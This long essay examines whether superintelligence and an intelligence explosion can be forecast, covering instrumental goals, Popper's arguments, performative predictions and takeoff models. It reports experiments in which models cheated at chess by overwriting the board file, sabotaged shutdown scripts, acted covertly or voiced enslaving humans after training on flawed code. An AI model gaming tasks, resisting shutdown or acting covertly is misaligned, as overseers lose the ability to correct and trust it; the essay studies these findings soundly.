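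Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict the outcome if the agent may lack the power to achieve it. Deep Blue was built to win at chess, but it lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, by 4 points to 2. Knowing the goal is also not enough when the agent faces an equally powerful opponent. When Stockfish plays a copy of itself, both sides have the goal of winning, and knowing this doesn't reveal which will win. Forecasting from goals therefore works best for a single superintelligence without serious rivals. If there were several with different aims, the outcome would depend on their moves, which people can't predict.

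Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he expects to arrive at the airport. He can expect this only because he knows where they are going. If a stranger were driving to a destination they hadn't mentioned, knowing that the stranger was an excellent driver would not help a passenger predict where they would end up.

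The point can be put as a sum over the goals that the agent might have:

P(outcome) = Σ P(goal) × P(outcome | goal).

For a very powerful agent, the last factor is close to 1 for whichever outcome its goal favours, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the goal. If we think there is a 70 per cent chance that a player will play ordinary chess and a 30 per cent chance that they will try to lose all their pieces, our confidence that they will deliver checkmate can't rise much above 70 per cent, however brilliant they are.

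### Goals that serve other goals

A forecaster who doesn't know a superintelligence's ultimate goals might still predict its intermediate ones. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from being changed. Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" and called these aims convergent instrumental goals. For example, an agent that wants to fill the universe with park benches, a goal Bostrom imagined in 1998, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because there will be fewer benches if it is.

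A toy model shows why this might hold for goals in general. An agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among *n* others. If we draw a value for each of the *n* + 1 outcomes at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The probability that the agent does better by running is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 75 per cent when *n* is 3 and 99 per cent when *n* is 99. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that extend this kind of counting to agents that make a long series of choices.

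The model's result depends on assuming that values are random. Nobody builds an AI by choosing its values at random, and if developers succeeded in making a system value shutting down on request, the count would be irrelevant. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that the argument supports less than Bostrom hoped even if desires are random. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), he used decision theory to work out which choices a rational agent with random desires would favour. He found tendencies to leave less to chance, to preserve one's own desires and to keep more choices open for later, but no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

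The philosopher Christian Tarsney argued in 2025 that the claim that agents will seek power by default has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. We often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals. For example, a data centre gives more power to an agent that wants to prove theorems, while a thousand square kilometres of forest gives more to one that wants to protect owls. Tarsney thinks the prediction works better for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If so, instrumental reasoning is more informative about the kind of superintelligence that worries people than about ordinary AI systems, though it still doesn't reveal what such an agent would do with the world once it had control.

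Instrumental reasoning also bears on whether a superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it, as the track hypothesis requires. Bostrom said in 1998 that it would not change its most fundamental values. An agent that wants park benches can foresee that it will build fewer if it stops wanting them, and Gallow's result about preserving desires agrees with this. Vinge had suggested otherwise in 1993, when he considered what immortality would do to a person. He thought a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with "the soul that it was originally". Bostrom's argument is stronger for an agent with one clear goal that it can compare with the alternatives. People mostly have many vague and conflicting aims, and they often discover what they want by changing their minds. An AI that resembled people in this way might change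 its values without deciding to.

### Do trained systems have the goals their developers intended?

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Developers of a large language model instead reward some outputs over others, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces more of what they reward. They know what they rewarded, but many different goals could have led to the same behaviour in training.

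*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) could still use a chess program as an example of something safely predictable outside its own domain. A novice can't imagine every move it might make, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In February 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies the dangers of AI, gave several language models access to the computer running a chess game and told them to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in over a third of its games, and in some it overwrote the file that recorded the position of the pieces, so that the engine resigned. It was easy to predict that the model would try to win, but the researchers had to run the experiment to find out what it would treat as a win.

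Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists what a system would need before it tried to stop somebody from switching it off, including the knowledge that it is a computer with an off-switch and the ability to plan backwards from its goals. Machine learning was nowhere near that point when it was written. In 2025 Palisade gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

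This looks like the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted, but it may instead have been confusion about which instruction took priority, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment with instructions that gave the shutdown priority, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some other models still interfered even when explicitly told not to. The difference matters for forecasting because confusion about instructions should become rarer as models improve, whereas a tendency to protect unfinished work might not.

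Training can also change much more of a model's behaviour than its designers intend. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers made claims such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security lesson, so the model's later behaviour depended on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself. Someone who knew only that the developers had trained the model on flawed code would not have predicted the remarks about enslaving humans.

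More encouragingly, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that training o3 to reason about written rules against acting covertly cut its rate of covert actions in their tests from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Part of the improvement may have come from the model detecting more often that it was being tested, which the researchers found makes covert actions rarer. They couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

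In a 2012 paper, Bostrom named "design competence" as one basis for predicting a superintelligence. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. The 2025 experiments suggest that designers did not yet have this competence, though they tested models much weaker than a superintelligence, often in situations that the researchers had chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, but warned in it that its training methods are imperfect and that a model might not fit the description. Anyone trying to predict the models' behaviour from their designers' goals could then have read what Anthropic wanted them to value, but would still have had to find out whether they valued it.

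## Can future discoveries be predicted, and does a published forecast change what it predicts?

Nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence, so a forecast of one is partly a forecast of what people will discover. Karl Popper thought that science could never predict future discoveries. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws that let people predict its course.

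Popper argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He inferred that we can't predict the future course of history. If so, there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism, which aims to produce one, fails. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the inference with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation but could not have known what farmers would later learn about growing food.

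The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for finding this premise convincing in itself, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", which he admitted was not a proof. He based his proof on his arguments about machines that predict their own future, and extended them to societies of scientists and machines.

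Popper allowed economists to predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and said he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge influences events. This leaves room for forecasts of next year's births, which depend very little on new discoveries. It doesn't help much with the singularity, because a transition in which machines take over research depends on new discoveries at every stage.

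### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to state the concept.

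This resembles Roden's claim that an accurate simulation of a disconnection would tend to be a disconnection itself. In both cases, anyone who foresees the thing completely already has it. But a running simulation of a mind may think, whereas a description of a wheel is only a design. Forecasters who worked out the exact design of the first superintelligence could still decide not to build it.

People can also have an invention, or predict it in detail, without knowing how it will affect the world. Potters in ancient Mexico made small clay animals on wheels, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built a cart, perhaps because there were no large animals to pull one.

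In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch separates prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, like the date of the next eclipse. A prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet, including anything that depends on future discoveries. Deutsch objects even to giving such futures probabilities. Russian roulette players can work out their odds because they know how many chambers the revolver has, but people in 1900 couldn't have given odds for nuclear power or the internet because they hadn't thought of them.

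However, nuclear energy took less than fifteen years to become conceivable. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* describes "atomic bombs" and a scientist who learns to release the energy of atoms in 1933, the year the physicist Leo Szilard actually thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wells came close on the date but was wrong about how the weapon would work, since his bombs go on exploding for weeks. Although one lucky guess by a novelist is not a method, it shows that someone can foresee roughly what a discovery will make possible without having made it.

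A forecaster in 1900 could also have assigned some probability to an energy source that nobody had thought of yet, since oil wells and power stations had both appeared in the previous century. This would have been better than assuming that people would burn coal forever, though it would have revealed nothing about nuclear physics.

### Forecasting a discovery without making it

*Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, argues that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. He defined future knowledge as what people will know later and don't know now, so nobody can have any of it now. The article compares him with a professor who tells his students that they can't know the right answers to the questions they don't know the right answers to. The professor is correct, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. The author expects future discoveries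 to surprise us but denies that logic can establish this. I think that is right, and it makes Popper's claim an empirical one about how much of the future depends on discoveries that people can't yet foresee.

The philosopher Peter Urbach also questioned Popper's logic in his 1978 article "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?". Even if Popper's proof succeeds for whole societies, it establishes very little, because a society that can't predict all of its future knowledge may still be able to predict parts of it. For example, it may be able to predict the population its next census will report to within a few per cent.

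People have sometimes predicted that scientists would solve a problem years before anyone had the solution. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat by about 1931 unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. He expected them to succeed, probably by using electricity from sources such as Niagara Falls. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated a different process, which combined nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and a factory was using it by 1913. Crookes correctly predicted that chemists would make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air, but he did not foresee Haber's process.

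The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA by 2005, and finished in 2003. Its leaders could not have known the sequence without doing the work. They were also wrong about some of what they would find. Many biologists expected about 100,000 genes, but there turned out to be roughly 20,000.

Other forecasts of this kind have failed badly. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control nuclear fusion within two decades, and there is still no fusion power station. The genome researchers already had a method that worked on short stretches of DNA and mostly needed to make it faster and cheaper, whereas the fusion researchers had to overcome obstacles they hadn't yet discovered. If superintelligence needs only larger and cheaper versions of existing methods, its date should be about as predictable as the genome's. If it needs a new idea,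 Bhabha's forecast is the better comparison. AI researchers disagree about which it needs.

People can also predict how fast a field will move. In 1975, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Engineers roughly kept up that pace for decades, using manufacturing techniques that nobody in 1975 could have described. Moore did not need to foresee those techniques because he was predicting only their combined result.

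### Boole, Frege and the computer industry

Roden's example is almost the reverse of MacIntyre's wheel. Boole and Frege developed logic that later shaped programming languages. Anyone could read their work, but forecasters had no comparable industry to help them guess where it would lead.

Victorian forecasters did have a few hints of modern computing. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace suggested that such a machine might compose music. By 1870 the economist William Stanley Jevons had built a "logic piano", which solved problems in George Boole's logic. But Claude Shannon did not show in detail until 1937 how engineers could use Boole's algebra to design electrical switching circuits. A Victorian forecaster might have expected machines that reason, but not an industry that employs millions of people.

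The example also relies on hindsight, because Roden chose two thinkers whose work turned out to matter. Most abstract research of the time led to no industry. A forecaster who predicted that each new theory would not change the world would have been right nearly every time. That record would not have helped anyone who cared about the exceptions, and a disconnection would be an exception.

Several AI companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, so forecasters at least know what to look for. Boole was not trying to start an industry, so his example would fit the singularity better if the decisive step came from research that nobody now connects with AI.

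### A forecast that its readers make true or false

Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932, the year before he thought of the chain reaction. He later said he kept his patent on it secret because Wells had shown him what a chain reaction would mean. Wells's forecast was therefore one of the influences on the event it predicted. Moore's forecast also influenced what it predicted, because chip companies came to use it as a timetable for their work.

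Publishing a forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. According to McDonough, Marx's published theory did this by letting capitalists learn where capitalism was weak and change their ways before the revolution came. This is plausible but hard to check. Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance for German workers in 1883 partly to draw them away from socialism, but he was responding to a political movement, not just to Marx's theory.

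The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because a published forecast can change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the 1954 replies by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon. They asked whether a forecast could come true after everyone had heard it and reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Simon studied election polls.

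Let *p* be the published probability of an event and *R*(*p*) its actual probability once people have reacted. A published forecast is correct if

*R*(*p*) = *p*.

Suppose that *R* is continuous, meaning that the actual probability never jumps as the forecast changes gradually. The actual probability can't be below a published forecast of 0 or above a published forecast of 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the actual probability starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal somewhere. With several quantities, the proof needs a theorem from topology, but the idea is similar.

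For example, suppose that forecasters publish the probability that an AI system will escape its developers' control within five years. The higher the figure, the more care companies and governments take, so that

*R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*.

If the forecasters publish 80 per cent, the actual probability falls to 40 per cent. If they then publish 40 per cent, people relax and it rises to 60. A correct forecast must equal the probability that results from publishing it, so *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.8/1.5, or about 53 per cent. The forecasters could also find this figure by repeatedly publishing the probability that resulted from their last forecast. After 60 per cent they would publish 50, then 55, then 52.5, halving the error each time. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows more generally that there is exactly one correct forecast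 if any change in the forecast changes the actual probability by at most some fixed fraction of that amount.

The correct forecast is not necessarily the best one to publish. If the forecasters publish 53 per cent, they are right, and the escape is more likely than not. If they announced that it was certain, they would be wrong, but the actual probability would fall to 30 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting well in the existing conditions) from steering (using a prediction to change them). Forecasters who want to prevent a disaster have a reason to steer by exaggerating. But if people notice, they will believe the next forecast less, and the formula for *R* will no longer hold.

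A correct public forecast can exist, but even honest forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they would need to know *R*, including how far people will believe them.

### When people react all at once

The proof fails if the response has a jump. Suppose a government will halt the riskiest AI projects if the published probability of an escape is 50 per cent or more, and will otherwise do nothing. The actual probability is 20 per cent with the halt and 80 per cent without it. A forecast below 50 per cent therefore makes the actual probability 80 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent or more makes it 20 per cent, so every possible forecast is wrong. The government has the same effect as the machine that reads a prediction and does the opposite, even though it isn't trying to make the forecast wrong.

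Real governments rarely respond so mechanically. Suppose instead that there is no chance of a halt if the published forecast is 45 per cent, that a halt is certain if it is 55, and that the chance rises steadily in between. The actual probability then falls from 80 to 20 per cent without a jump, and a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. But if the forecasters publish 51 per cent by mistake, the actual probability is 44. Each point of error in the forecast moves the actual probability six points in the other direction. So although the theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, nobody could reliably find it.

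Scholars disagree about how often society responds smoothly to forecasts. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, such as Richard Henshel, think the theorem hardly ever applies because real reactions aren't continuous. It adds that the 1954 papers showed only that correct public forecasts were possible. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

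A more recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), looks better for forecasters because it proves that they can always make calibrated forecasts, however people react. Forecasts are calibrated if, for instance, about 30 per cent of the events given a 30 per cent chance happen. In the example of the government that halts projects at 50 per cent, a forecaster with many similar cases could switch at random between 49 and 50 per cent. Half the cases would then have an 80 per cent chance and half a 20 per cent chance, so about half the events would happen. The singularity would presumably happen only once, so forecasters couldn't rely on being right on average over many singularities.

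Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives examples in which the forecasts match the frequencies perfectly but explain none of the differences between outcomes. Similarly, a traffic service might say every morning that each of two roads has a 50 per cent chance of being the busier one. Drivers would learn nothing from this and choose at random, so the service would be right about the frequencies without helping anyone pick a road.

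The opposite problem arises when people follow a forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this with the formula

*R*(*p*) = *αp* + (1 − *α*)*q*,

where *q* is the probability if nobody publishes anything and *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast pulls the event towards itself. If *q* is 0.3 and *α* is 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 raises the actual probability to 0.6. If *α* is 1, every forecast comes true, and a forecaster's perfect record is no evidence of any understanding.

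Palacio-Vera attributes the two kinds of response to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money because they expect a run on the bank. In a group of trackers who fully believe the forecasters, a public forecast can be correct even when a private one can't.

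AI companies could be trackers or hermits. A company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to is a tracker, and a forecast that superintelligence is near may help bring it nearer. A company is a hermit if it neglects safety research because it expects others to do it. If every company reasons this way, a forecast that somebody will solve the safety problem makes a solution less likely.

### AI forecasts that people acted on

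People have already acted on forecasts about AI in a few cases, though it is often unclear how much difference the forecast made. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Hawley justified it by saying that experts projected unemployment of up to 10 to 20 per cent in the next five years. He may have wanted such a bill anyway, but he used the forecast to argue for it.

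The influence is clearer when a company acts on its own forecast. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to be able to help novices make known biological weapons. The next month it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it had planned for such models, although it had no definite evidence that this model could give that help. If nobody ever uses the model to make a weapon, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the forecast was wrong.

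A scenario can have effects even if its authors don't offer it as a forecast. In February 2026 Citrini Research published an imaginary report from June 2028, in which so many office workers have lost their jobs to AI that the economy is in crisis. Citrini said this was a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day, shares fell in several companies the report mentioned, including DoorDash and American Express. Investors were also worried about tariffs that day, so the report was probably not the only cause.

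Forecasts about AI may affect AI systems as well as people, because language models learn from text that includes people's predictions about AI. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in a study published in January 2026. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and gave some of them extra documents about AI systems that behave badly and others extra documents about AI systems that behave well. The documents about bad behaviour made the models more likely to choose harmful actions in tests, while those about good behaviour cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these effects but did not remove them.

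## What do existing models and exercises say about an intelligence explosion?

Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion start from a single short equation. Let *I* be the intelligence of machines, on a scale where today's level is 1, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^(1+*e*).

Here *k* is the growth rate at the start, and *e* measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. If *e* is 0, intelligence grows by the same percentage every year and never becomes infinite. If *e* is positive, the percentage rises as intelligence rises. Each small gain d*I* takes a time of d*I*/(*kI*^(1+*e*)), and adding up these times for every gain from 1 to infinity gives a finite total:

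*t** = 1/(*ke*).

This is a finite-time singularity, meaning that a quantity in an equation becomes infinite at a definite date. If *k* is 0.1 a year, the singularity comes after 10 years when *e* is 1, 20 years when *e* is 0.5 and 100 years when *e* is 0.1.

The date can therefore be calculated from the initial conditions only if *e* is known, and *e* is hard to estimate from early measurements. In the first year, intelligence grows by 11.1 per cent if *e* is 1, by 10.6 per cent if *e* is 0.1 and by 10.5 per cent if *e* is 0. To distinguish a singularity in ten years from one in a hundred, or from none, a forecaster would have to measure intelligence to within a fraction of a per cent, which is far more precisely than anyone can. After three years, the totals are 43, 36 and 35 per cent, so the ten-year case has begun to stand out, but the other two still look alike.

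The equation can't describe the period after the singularity. When *e* is 1, its solution is *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which gives an intelligence of −10 in year 11.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats the date when an equation reaches infinity as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before then. The equation can still fit well for a while, as exponential growth fits the early spread of an epidemic.

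### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a forecast of this kind in *Science*, for the number of people on Earth. They fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over roughly two thousand years:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the calendar year. This is a solution of the equation above with *e* close to 1. The population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday. They put the date in their title and joked that our descendants would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

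They also had a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. Animals that compete for a fixed food supply multiply more slowly as they become more crowded. People can cooperate and invent, so a larger population might find ways to support a still larger one.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
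| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the formula's predictions were too low. When the mathematician James Serrin checked it in 1975, the population was larger than predicted. The growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 per cent a year. It fell because the average number of children per woman dropped from about five to between two and three. The United Nations' population figure for November 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

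People could have known in 1960 that the formula would eventually fail. It requires an annual growth rate of about 99 per cent divided by the number of years left, which is nearly 4 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. Even if every woman of childbearing age had a baby every year, the population would grow by only about a quarter a year, and the formula required more than that from the end of 2022. It failed decades earlier because people chose to have smaller families, which the formula did not account for.

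### The time it takes to go round the loop

A human population can't grow infinitely fast, partly because children need years to grow up before they have children. Ord argues that AI has a similar limit. A system that helps build its successor must finish the work, and then someone has to train the successor, so progress comes in steps. He calls the length of a step the generation time.

If every generation takes three months, there are only four in a year. Each can improve on the last by any finite factor, even a million, and intelligence will still be finite at the end of the year. To reach infinity by a definite date, the machines must go through infinitely many generations before it. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

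- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains add up to an infinite one.

The standard illustration of infinite growth, with steps of two years, one year, six months and so on, meets the first condition. If the *n*th generation instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the generations also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so they can't produce a singularity, however large the gains are.

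Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero, since some steps, such as building a chip factory or training a large model, can be shortened only so far. He finds it more plausible that growth would accelerate while AI takes over the research and the generations get shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential than before once the generations can't get any shorter. Growth would finally level off as the possible improvements run out.

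Growth can be extremely fast without a singularity. If a system improves by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and so on up to 120 per cent in the twelfth, it ends the year about 310 times better. Even if this pattern continues, the improvement never becomes infinite. Rising monthly growth rates are therefore not enough to conclude that a singularity is coming, but a government would still have only a year to respond to a change this large.

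Ord also warns that whether progress looks exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential in odds. If researchers can't agree on the natural scale for intelligence, they can't agree on whether it is accelerating. Some quantities can even reach infinity harmlessly. For example, a system's average time between errors becomes infinite once it stops making errors on a given set of tasks, even though it may still be incapable of many others.

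### When research outruns the difficulty of ideas

The exponent *e* has a meaning in economics. Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 in which new ideas depend on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered. For AI software it becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*),

where *A* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If human researchers do the work and their number stays the same, growth slows down.

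If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation then has *A* to the power 1 + *λ* − *β*, which makes *e* equal to *λ* − *β*. Economists usually state the condition as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the research force grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and fades if *r* is below 1.

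In September 2026, twenty-two researchers applied this condition to AI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, so it doesn't require anything to become infinite. It uses earlier estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

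Their averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, which makes *e* 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. In the model, the rate of progress becomes infinite less than two months later. Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down there, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and computer speed is limited.

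The result depends heavily on *r*. With all else equal, the tenfold speed-up would take about five years if *r* were 1.1 and would never happen if *r* were 0.9. The 90 per cent intervals for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third rules out a process that fades. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, and some of the progress attributed to research may have come from having more chips, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

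Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes about half a million tokens. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, they would do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

It is less clear whether 20 million researchers could find enough to do, because they would share the same chips for their experiments. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments reveal what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and leave open how much training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress.

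### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

These estimates assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also from September, ask about the feedback now, while people still do much of the work. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added more people or chips. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

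1. the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs;
2. the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model;
3. the extra capability that comes from more efficient software.

The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is about 1. The third is about 6.5, judging by how scores have risen with computing power. For an intelligence explosion, the second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15 per cent more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

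Nobody has measured the second quantity directly. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, whereas early in 2025 it was unclear whether such tools helped at all. Claude gained 16 points over the same period, so the reported gain works out at about 9 per cent a point. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, the engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops, though apparently strengthening, are "not currently strong enough". They also think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But the most recent points may have had a much larger effect than the average.

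The first quantity is uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure, the first quantity rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would exceed it. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion therefore depends on which published estimates one uses.

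Two researchers who co-wrote the paper say much the same in a note from METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite the paper and agree that the threshold has not been reached, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

An explosion might also begin before anybody notices. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. The equivalent for AI compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number passes 1, improvements begin to compound, but at first the acceleration may be too small to notice, just as the three curves at the start of this section are almost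 identical in their first year. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1, if companies are buying more chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by the AI researcher Tom Davidson and three economists, adds a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output pays for further research. Feedback that is too weak in software alone to produce explosive growth might be strong enough when combined with hardware research and investment. The investment loop should be slower, because factories and power stations take years to build.

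Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at making software more efficient, because efficiency gains are easy to check automatically, without becoming much better at tasks where success is hard to define. They also expect "growth spurts". If training had two equally expensive stages and AI could improve only one of them, the spurt would end once that stage was free and the total cost had halved.

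### Models of the whole takeoff

Several groups have modelled the takeoff year by year, rather than only a threshold for it. Davidson built an early model of this kind for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023. Its main inputs are the amount of computing needed to train an AI that could do every cognitive task, and how much less would be enough for an AI that could do a fifth of them. From these inputs and assumptions about spending and research, the model calculates the time between the two stages. Davidson's median estimate was about three years. The result is most sensitive to the gap between the two training requirements, which is unknown because nobody has trained either system.

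In 2025 the research group Epoch AI released GATE, a model of the whole economy that includes AI. In the model, investors buy computing power, which lets AI do more kinds of work. This raises output, which pays for more computing power. GATE projects investment, automation and economic growth, and the results depend on how much computing power full automation requires and how easily people can shift to the remaining work. The simulated investors spend what is best in the long run. With the default settings, they already spend many times what real companies spent in 2025. Either real investors were too cautious or the model leaves out good reasons for caution, such as doubt about whether the automation will arrive.

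*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses a more direct method. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the research. It assumes that AI able to replace the best programmers would make research five times as fast, and that AI able to replace the best researchers would make it 25 times as fast. At 25 times the speed, a step that would take people ten years takes about five months. The inputs are mostly judgements, since nobody has seen how long people take to get from superhuman researchers to superintelligence, and changing any of them changes the estimated date of superintelligence.

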